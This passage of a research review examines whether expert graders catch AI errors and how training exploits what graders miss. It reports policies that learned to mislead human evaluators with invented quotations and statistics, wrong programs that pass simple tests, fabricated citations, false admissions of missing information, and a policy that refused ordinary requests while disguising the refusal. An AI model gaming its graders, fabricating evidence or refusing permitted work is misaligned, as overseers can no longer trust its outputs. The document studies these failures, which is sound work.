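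Eriksson's result is usually good news for expert grading, but that depends on which experts the developer hires. Both abstracts were social science, and the equation impressed people with social science degrees as a group, though they were closest to the subject. It didn't impress the people who knew about equations. Experience reading research didn't help either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. A sociologist grading answers about sociology will probably notice a misdescribed study but may still accept a meaningless formula.

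Eriksson's study can't show that the formula misleads social scientists more than laypeople, because it puts historians and sociologists in the same category and everyone who took part had a postgraduate degree.

### Missing what is in plain view

Other experiments put something odd in front of people and count how many notice. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see a fully visible but unexpected object while busy with a task. In the best-known medical example, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the last scan contained a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

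Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people without medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla, so the result doesn't show that expertise blinded the radiologists. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that only four people across the two groups noticed it, too few to show whether expertise made any difference. The radiologists did find more nodules than the untrained group, which was the task they had been given.

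Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (2022). The table shows their average alongside three comparisons that Hults and colleagues describe.

| Task and unexpected object | More experienced people who missed it | Less experienced people who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 studies | 56% of experts | 62% of novices |
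| Lung scans, a gorilla | 83% of radiologists | 100% of people without medical training |
| Simulated traffic stop, a gun on the dashboard | 33% of experienced police officers | 58% of police trainees |
| Surgical cases, a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 96% of anaesthesiologists | 93% of residents |

In the pooled studies, novices had about a third higher odds of missing the object than experts, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.78 to 2.28) is compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage for experts to a large advantage. The anaesthesiologists did slightly worse than the residents, but only 34 of the 699 participants noticed the gorilla's head, so a handful of people could reverse that order.

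Experience helps in some of these tasks. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* describes an experiment by Memmert in which people who had played basketball for over ten years were more likely than novices to notice a gorilla walking through a game on video. One explanation is that a practised task takes less attention, which leaves more for everything else. The police officers' success suggests that experts also notice things that matter in their work, though Ekelund and colleagues found that an object's relevance to the experts' field made no notable difference.

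One later study did find experts doing worse. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, gave professional fingerprint analysts and novices prints to compare and embedded a gorilla in one of them. The analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen think analysts learn to filter out whatever is irrelevant to a match, and they had placed the gorilla where it was largely irrelevant, so they don't see the misses as a flaw.

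That seems right, and it limits what the study can show about graders, because an analyst who overlooks a gorilla but matches the prints correctly hasn't approved an error. But the filtering could become a problem if something important appears where experts have learned not to look. They may also filter without choosing to. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that briefly showing radiologists a chest X-ray with a nodule on one side shifted their attention, even though the nodule was irrelevant to their task. People without radiology training showed no such shift.

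Experts also overlook things that matter. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to notice signs of the swollen nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans they read each week predicted who noticed.

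The study had no novice group, but one would probably have added little, because most laypeople wouldn't recognise a breast mass on a scan even if they looked straight at it. Nearly all novices will miss an error that takes expertise to recognise, so experts can hardly do worse on it. The candidates for expert-specific blind spots are therefore errors that a non-expert could catch by looking up a fact, reading every line or asking why something odd is there. This excludes most of the subtle scientific mistakes that people worry about and leaves mundane ones, such as a wrong page number or a dose that no longer matches the guideline.

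### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Graders of AI answers read text, where they can overlook different things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied graders who were about as well informed as possible, because they were scientists judging answers about their own papers.

Before the main study, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their papers. They and the developer of the question-answering system then labelled the problems in its answers. Of the 49 different labels, 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. In an answer about how a microphone array was tested, for example, the developer noted that crucial information was missing, but only the scientist recognised a mistake about the order of the tests. The developer's own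 labels more often concerned how well the system extracted information and handled different formats. The two sides evidently did not notice all the same problems, though the figures count labels rather than errors caught, and the developer was a language-technology specialist rather than a novice.

For the main study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten other scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, all with at least ten years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and then thought aloud while reading the answers. The system generated the answers with Mixtral, an open model small enough to run on local machines, using passages from the papers.

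The scientists were good at judging the science. They all compared answers with their papers and were exacting about numbers, tables and equations. All ten noticed places where the model had misread a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. One asked what a diffractive optic was, and the model listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist objected at once that these devices work by diffraction. The answer used the right vocabulary, and a reader who didn't know the physics might well have approved it.

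Only one of the scientists set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others noticed a wrong one by accident, for example when a scientist saw a mistake in their own name. In the second half of the session, the scientists worked through a list of 34 questions about possible errors, including fabricated citations. According to the study's table, eight scientists identified fabricated citations at this stage, although the text names only five. Either figure is a large increase, even though the scientists had learned no new science in between.

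Every scientist used the list after already reading the answers, so a second look may account for some of the increase, but probably not for most of it. Invented terminology and invented numbers were also each reported by only one scientist in the first half, and no one else reported them in the second. The list couldn't direct attention to invented equations, invented technical claims or false background knowledge, all of which scientists had noticed in the first half. It had no questions about them because the team hadn't come across them when drawing it up.

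Most of the scientists liked answers that admitted a limitation. One called such an admission "a very virtuous response". But the system sometimes claimed that information was missing when it wasn't. It told one scientist that a paper gave no specific numerical results, but the scientist knew they were in a table on page 8. A grader who hadn't written the paper could easily have mistaken this for honesty. If graders generally reward admissions of ignorance, training against them could encourage false admissions that only a close reader of the source would catch.

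Martin-Boyle and colleagues had no lay group, so their study can't show whether experts are more likely than laypeople to leave citations unchecked. They might be, since a layperson who can't judge the physics has little to check except whether the references exist, while a physicist would rather spend the two hours on more interesting questions. But a layperson might also be satisfied just to see a reference. The model's age matters less here than in a study of error rates, because a better model may fabricate fewer citations but wouldn't make scientists more likely to look them up.

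### Missing knowledge and missing checks

A grader can approve an error because she lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because she skipped a check she was able to do. Her approval looks the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask similar experts to look specifically for the error. If they find it, lack of knowledge wasn't why the grader missed it.

Hults and colleagues describe a study that comes close to testing whether experts miss things because they aren't looking for them. In brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. In another case, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who had been told to look for melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object in an eye. This doesn't show what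 they would have found with different instructions, but it fits the same pattern.

Several things can keep an expert from doing a check she knows how to do:

- **Attention.** Hults and colleagues report an experiment in which surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation. Of those who had to count instrument movements, 8% noticed a swab left at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who just watched. An expert scoring an answer on a dozen criteria is in some ways in the position of the people counting.
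- **Time.** Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the effort of verifying references in a limited session was one reason the scientists skipped them, along with not knowing that models often invent them. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. The scoring method also changed between rounds, so density may not be the whole explanation.
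- **Trust.** The radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier saw a run of correct suggestions before the misleading ones. A policy that improves during training gives its graders a similar run of good answers, and they may relax just as the remaining errors become harder to find.
- **An error already found.** Radiologists who have noticed one abnormality are less likely to notice another. This does no harm if a single error is enough to reject an answer. It matters more if the expert corrects the answer and sends it back as a model of good work.

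Experts do sometimes lack the knowledge to catch an error. Väth and colleagues cite a study in which biology professors were less accurate on statements that contradicted basic principles of biology than on those that agreed with them. They also cite research suggesting that experts overestimate how well they understand their own specialty. This overconfidence links gaps in knowledge to failures to check, because someone who is sure of a fact has no reason to look it up.

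The doctor with the outdated drug dose could look up the new one in a minute. As long as a reliable source exists, a developer can address her ignorance by requiring her to consult it. But if the guideline is wrong, checking it would confirm the wrong dose.

If nearly all experts skip the same check, a policy can learn to exploit that as easily as a false belief they share. Nine of the ten scientists skipped checking citations, and programmers may nearly all skip the same checks when they judge code by running a few simple tests. Mathematicians who check AI-written proofs face a similar problem. But a skipped check is much easier to fix than a shared false belief. For example, a program can look up whether each reference exists, however many there are.

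### From a missed error to a rewarded one

None of these studies involved a policy that learned from the people judging it, and most measured only whether people noticed something. An error that graders miss goes unpenalized, but training will favor it over correct answers only if graders approve of it more.

The experiments with neuroscience and equations measured extra approval, and the relevant experts were mostly unaffected. Most of the experiments in which experts missed something didn't measure approval. Together, the experiments show that experts overlook some errors and that some cues win over people outside the relevant field, but none shows an error that experts but not novices rate above the truth.

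Fabricated citations show why the difference matters. Suppose experts approve 90% of answers with a genuine reference and 70% of answers with none, and that one expert in ten looks references up and rejects fabricated ones. Answers with a fabricated reference then get 81% approval. The approval rates are invented, but the one-in-ten figure is taken from the scientists' rate of checking. Suppose also that before training, 5% of the policy's answers have a genuine reference, 25% a fabricated one and 70% none. Under the formula from the previous section, fabricated references rise to about 40% of answers at β = 0.05. With stronger pressure, at β = 0.02, they fall to about 5%, because stronger pressure increasingly favors genuine references, which have the highest approval rate.

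When the policy can't produce a genuine reference for a question, nothing it can write scores higher than a fabricated one, so more training against the graders makes fabrication more common. The same blind spot can therefore be harmless or serious depending on what else the policy can write, and a study of the graders alone can't show which.

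## Training experiments with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained policies on reading questions and programming problems, then had people judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators' approval rose much more than accuracy did, and they found the remaining wrong programs harder to catch. Critics later found that in the reading experiment the policy was not given most of each story and the reward model was given none of it, so the programming result is the better evidence. Neither Wen and colleagues nor the critics varied how expert the evaluators were.

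### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues kept two answer options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it, but only the choice counted towards correctness. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

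Both policies were small open models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers, then applied reinforcement learning in three separate setups:

- In one reading setup, the reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, which Wen and colleagues took from an earlier study of AI debate. They call this reward task-specific.
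- In the other reading setup, the reward model learned from comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies to their own prompts. They call this reward general.
- In programming, a program earned the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and nothing otherwise. A test was simple if many of the starting policy's programs passed it.

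The evaluators who judged the final answers supplied none of these rewards. Training used stand-ins for human judgement, so the study tests whether tricks learned against a stand-in also work on people. The policy couldn't learn any individual evaluator's habits, and evaluators couldn't penalise a trick when it first appeared, as they might if the developer kept collecting fresh feedback.

Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers. The two-test reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between an evaluator's verdict and the program's true correctness was only 0.49.

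For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who were too inaccurate or who agreed blindly with the model. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues kept 10 of 20 recruits after a similar trial. These were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

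The study calls these people expert human subjects, which overstates their expertise. A student who programs well in Python has relevant skill, but developers who pay for expert grading usually want working professionals. There are no obvious experts in reading a story for comprehension.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts.

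### Approval rose and accuracy barely moved

The table shows the changes from before training to after. The false positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both times, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
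| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators who became less accurate | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, to between 1.5 and 1.6 times its earlier level. Correctness hardly changed in any setup, and Wen and colleagues measured a fall of 1.8 points with the general reward.

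With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The scoring inflates this error rate slightly because "not sure" counted as a rejection, so undecided evaluators were marked wrong whenever the answer was right.

Reduced effort doesn't explain the decline in evaluators' accuracy. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The programming sample is small, though. Nine of ten evaluators became less accurate, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), while both reading results are much clearer (p = 0.003).

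In the reading task, the arguments for wrong answers became more convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Before training, the policy chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money, and defended it with vague remarks about savings and submissions. After training, it chose the same option but added invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The statistics were about gains to national economies, so they wouldn't have supported the answer even if they had been real.

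The policy had invented evidence before training too, but often so badly that evaluators noticed. Some of its early arguments started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments defended one option throughout, so evaluators who had relied on contradictions to spot wrong answers could no longer do so.

### Wrong programs that pass simple tests

The programming results come closest to showing that training moves errors to what evaluators miss. Of every 100 problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved the incorrect program for about 30 before training and about 48 after, so the number of missed errors rose as well as their share.

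The evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs. One problem described a queue at a cinema box office, where each person pays with a 25, 50 or 100 ruble note and the clerk must give change from the notes already collected. The starting policy's program checked the notes of the previous two people in the queue, even for people at the front who didn't have two people ahead of them, and evaluators easily spotted the mistake. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't make this mistake, and it passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote for it.

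The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained policy's program fooled the evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program. In another, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% and the starting policy's passed none, so training had made the program less wrong as well as more convincing.

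The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader check a program one part at a time. An evaluator who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, which these programs tended to pass.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that it learned to write programs that handle easy inputs. The reward required programs to handle two easy inputs, and people mostly test easy inputs, so such programs would satisfy both the reward requirement and the evaluators even if the policy had learned nothing about the evaluators.

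The result doesn't quite fit the simple theory either. Under the formula for training pressure, correct programs and programs that pass only the simple tests should have become more common together, because both earn the full reward. But correct programs barely became more common. Perhaps ways of passing easy tests carry over to new problems more readily than ways of solving the problems correctly, especially for a small model.

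Many of the evaluators' misses look like skipped checks rather than gaps in expertise, since experienced Python programmers presumably know how to test a program with a large number. A professional might routinely run harder tests. If so, she would catch some of these programs, and training against her would stop rewarding them. Errors her tests missed would remain, and the experiment can't show whether they would become more common.

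Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically, using a small classifier based on the policy's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The same approach worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. A detector that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore offer little protection against errors that arise because graders reward them.

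### A control rewarded for being right

To check whether the imperfect rewards caused the problem, Wen and colleagues trained the policies again with true correctness as the reward. A reading answer received the reward only if it was the right option, and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Accuracy rose this time. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the stand-ins, and approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. On the programming task, the evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

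The programming control is the closest the study comes to replacing a weak grader with a strong one. The weak grader ran two easy tests, and the strong one ran all the tests. Training against the strong grader produced a more accurate policy that misled people less, which supports the view that better graders remove errors.

But the strong grader was perfect by the benchmark's standard, which counted any program that passed all the tests as correct. A human expert would catch more errors than a grader that ran two easy tests and fewer than one that ran the full set. Wen and colleagues didn't train a policy against a grader in between, such as one that ran the ten simplest tests, so their results don't show whether errors disappear steadily as a grader improves or become concentrated in the cases it still doesn't test.

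### The stories missing from the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues published their study at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They called the effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") to distinguish it from the results of experiments that deliberately trained or prompted a model to mislead. They claimed that it arises from standard training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about how policies respond to rewards, accepted this claim without questioning it and called the study a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of training against a flawed reward.

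That reading became harder to defend after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They had planned to extend the experiment using AI feedback. When they reran the general-reward reading setup, the automated measures showed the same pattern of reward rising while accuracy slipped. But their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, and the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

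Chandna and colleagues suspected that the cause was a length limit in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument.

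In most cases, then, the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Before training, the policy was right about 52% of the time on two-option questions, barely better than guessing. Arguing more persuasively was almost the only way left to raise the reward. The invented policy with no genuine reference to cite was in the same position.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that misleading behaviour has occurred in production systems trained on user feedback. But they object that this experiment is weak evidence of how often it occurs when developers train on paid annotators' judgements, because a developer who found the stories missing would treat that as a bug and fix it.

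### What happened when the stories came back

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-reward reading setup. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and explaining afterwards as in the original. Finally, they wrote new prompts instructing the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word.

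This time accuracy rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%. (The training curves in the appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%.) With the story available, being right was a better way to earn reward than only sounding right.

To find out how much of the improvement came from the stories, they removed the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full stories must account for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't return, so either the new model or the new prompts had been enough to remove it.

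This weakens their claim that the original reward hacking was entirely due to missing information, because their own test recreated that lack of information and the hacking did not return. Their definition of hacking is also narrow. It excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays flat, although the original study's main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat.

The repair covers only one of the three setups, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and the group had an academic budget. Chandna and colleagues argue that the other reading setup has the same defects, which seems right, but they didn't retrain it. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, criticise studies of AI deception and similar behaviour for testing one configuration without checking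 which design choices matter. By that standard, the repaired experiment also needs more runs.

More importantly for displacement, no people judged the repaired policy's answers. It still got 28% of questions wrong, and those wrong answers might have been more convincing than the earlier ones. In the original experiment, evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. Nobody measured these rates for the repaired policy, but as an illustration, if they were the same, approved errors would fall from about 24 per 100 answers to about 20, and rejected errors from about 27 to about 8. Evaluators would miss fewer errors in total but a larger share of them. The repaired training may therefore still have increased the share of errors that evaluators miss, even if a rise in the number looks less likely.

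### How the programming result holds up

The code also truncated programming problems, though less severely. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit (their summary gives about 35%). The policy's programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code and so might explain part of the loss of readability.

The critics didn't retrain the programming policy, and in the forum version of their critique they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The control gives another reason to doubt that explanation. If the control policy was trained under the same length limits, as seems likely, then short inputs and outputs weren't enough on their own to mislead people, and the reward must have contributed.

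Unlike a reading reward that ignored the story, the programming reward also had some connection to correctness, because passing two genuine tests is evidence, though weak, that a program works. The setup is reasonably similar to a hurried code review, and its result shows how training can favour errors that a hurried reviewer doesn't check for.

### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that their work is a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They therefore regard the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They didn't prompt the policy to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. The flaws they built into the reward models also differed from those of the people the policy later misled. For these reasons they stand by the word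 "unintended", although they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

They also defend the setup as realistic. Common training software truncates long inputs, and they think many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading developers can. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because a person with little time can't check a long article for every answer.

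A developer can indeed create a misleading policy unintentionally, for example through a bug in the reward. But the published study presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing stories, so readers had no reason to think of it as a model organism.

The comparison with a hurried person is less convincing. The evaluators had only three minutes, but they had the passage and could look up a name or check a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The people whose verdicts the reward model imitated had no time limit. They didn't have the whole story, but the earlier study gave them other help, including a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was real.

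### Information, time and expertise

This dispute shows how easily an experiment about grading can mix up three things a good grader needs: the relevant material, enough time to use it and the skill to understand it. The judges in the reading experiments differed in the material and the time they had.

| Judge | Text available | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People who set the correct answers | Whole passage | No limit |
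| People whose verdicts the task-specific reward model imitated | Arguments and checked quotations, without the whole passage | No limit |
| Reward models in the original experiment | None of the passage | Does not apply |
| The 35 evaluators | Whole passage | Three minutes |
| Reward model in the repaired experiment | Whole passage | Does not apply |

Lack of time alone could explain many of the evaluators' mistakes. Most people take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes the evaluators could read roughly a fifth of a typical passage. The people who set the correct answers didn't need specialist training to do better, because they had time to finish reading.

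The repaired experiment shows that training can reward correct answers when both the policy and the reward model have the relevant text. It doesn't prove that better graders remove errors, because both models received the story at once, so the effect of giving it to the grader can't be separated from the effect of giving it to the policy. If only the reward model had received it, the policy would still have been guessing on most questions, and even an excellent grader can't reward reasoning that the policy lacks the information to produce.

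The same distinction applies to paid experts. A cardiologist who grades advice without the patient's test results may be no better able to assess it than the original reward model, which had to score an argument about a story it didn't have. A medical student with the results and a few hours to check might catch errors that the cardiologist misses. More time helps when graders skip checks, and expertise helps when they lack knowledge, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of expertise.

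Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and they suggest studying how the results change with more or less capable people. Some of their programmers had competition experience, but ten people are too few to divide into groups.

Researchers could answer part of the question without any new training by showing the same wrong programs, from before and after training, to novices, students and professional programmers. If the professionals' false positive rate rose as much as the students' did, the two-test reward would have produced errors that both groups tend to miss. If it didn't rise, professionals would at least catch the errors that training against weaker graders produces. Testing the effect of training against professionals would require a second round of training, with their judgements as the reward.

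No later study appears to have varied the ability of human evaluators in this way. The closest work uses automated judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy against three of them at once. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.2% to 73.3% with no change in accuracy, much like the original reading result. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) varies the judge's capability and includes a control trained on correct labels.

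## Training experiments with weaker and stronger automated graders

The most direct evidence on how a grader's quality affects the remaining errors comes from experiments in which models do the grading. Researchers can replace one automated grader with another while keeping the questions, the model being trained and the training settings the same. Doing this with people would require paying novices and experts to read many thousands of answers in separate training runs. Weak and strong models aren't equivalent to novices and experts, though, so the results may not apply to human graders.

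### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments. They studied how far a developer can train against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

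They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (gain − loss × d)

Here *d* is the square root of drift, which the section on theory uses to measure distance from the starting policy, and gain and loss are numbers fitted to the data. With invented values of 1 for gain and 0.25 for loss, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level when *d* is 4. Halving the loss doubles the height of the peak and moves it to *d* = 4. The formula for reinforcement learning is similar but has the logarithm of *d* inside the brackets. Gao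 and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller losses and reached higher peaks. With reinforcement learning, the gain was nearly the same at every size, so the benefit of a larger model came almost entirely from a slower decline. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

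These results measure how well a reward model imitates its grader, not how good the grader is, because the gold model was treated as right by definition. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment doesn't capture cases where people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A larger reward model would copy the gold model's mistakes more faithfully, and this would count as an improvement under the gold score.

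### What newer experiments have changed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of either the allowed drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Leaving constants aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 25%. A developer with few expert judgements should therefore stop training early, and buying more judgements of the same quality soon adds little. But the gold model is again right by definition, so the formula doesn't show the effect of better judgements.

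The effect of a grader's mistakes also depends on which answers it misjudges. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated what happens when a reward ranks only some answers wrongly. Quality collapsed as training pressure grew if the reward ranked the best few per cent of answers in reverse. But if it ranked the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest, training still came close to the best possible result at moderate pressure.

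They then measured how often rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave a higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred when it compared two answers directly. The rubrics did so in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because ties counted as mistakes, and a rubric often gives two good answers the same score. More discriminating rubrics delayed the decline in quality. An expert who is better than a novice only at catching blunders would have much higher average accuracy, but would add little once the policy stopped making them.

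Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen models to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, in imitation of the gold judge. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones raised the peak in the gold judge's scores and delayed the decline, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted. But every policy trained with these judges ended up with high scores from its own judge and low scores from the gold judge. When the training judge did reason, the gold judge's scores kept rising along with the training judge's.

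Although the reasoning judges had solved the problem by Gao's measure, one of the policies trained against them had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, and to add text that made the refusal look correct. Liu and colleagues found this by reading more than 100 of its answers. The gold judge still approved these answers after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred the policy's creative writing to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time. Training against the better judge had pushed the policy towards a failure that all the automated judges missed, though any human reader would have noticed the refusals.

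An ordinary accuracy test did not predict this. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the smallest successful reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but training against these two judges led to opposite results.

### A weak and a strong verifier on the same questions

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most useful comparison for judging whether training moves errors rather than removing them, because they recorded which mistakes training exploited as well as how many. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, taken from a collection written by models rather than experts. The experiment varied how well the verifier applied these rubrics.

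They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers as a reference panel. The panel took no part in training.

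A policy that improves will satisfy more criteria, and a policy that exploits its verifier will seem to. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just learned. They tested it every 25 training steps on 300 questions per field, and picked out the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

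exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel says the criterion is not met and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every criterion of every question. A variant of the earlier fever rubric shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at last test | Credited now | Panel models that accept it |
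|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Asks the child's age | 3 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to call a doctor | 4 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The credit for warning signs is excluded because it is old. The new credits have weights of 3, 2 and 4, for a total of 9. The panel unanimously rejects only the credit for the child's age, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/9, or 33%. If two rejections out of three were enough, the rate would be 7/9, or 78%. Mahmoud and colleagues chose the stricter rule to avoid overstating exploitation.

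### How much each verifier let through

The table compares the two verifiers before and during training. The agreement and wrong-credit figures come from the untrained policy's answers and use the panel's majority vote.

| Verifier and field | Agreement with the panel | Wrong credits, share of all judgements | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
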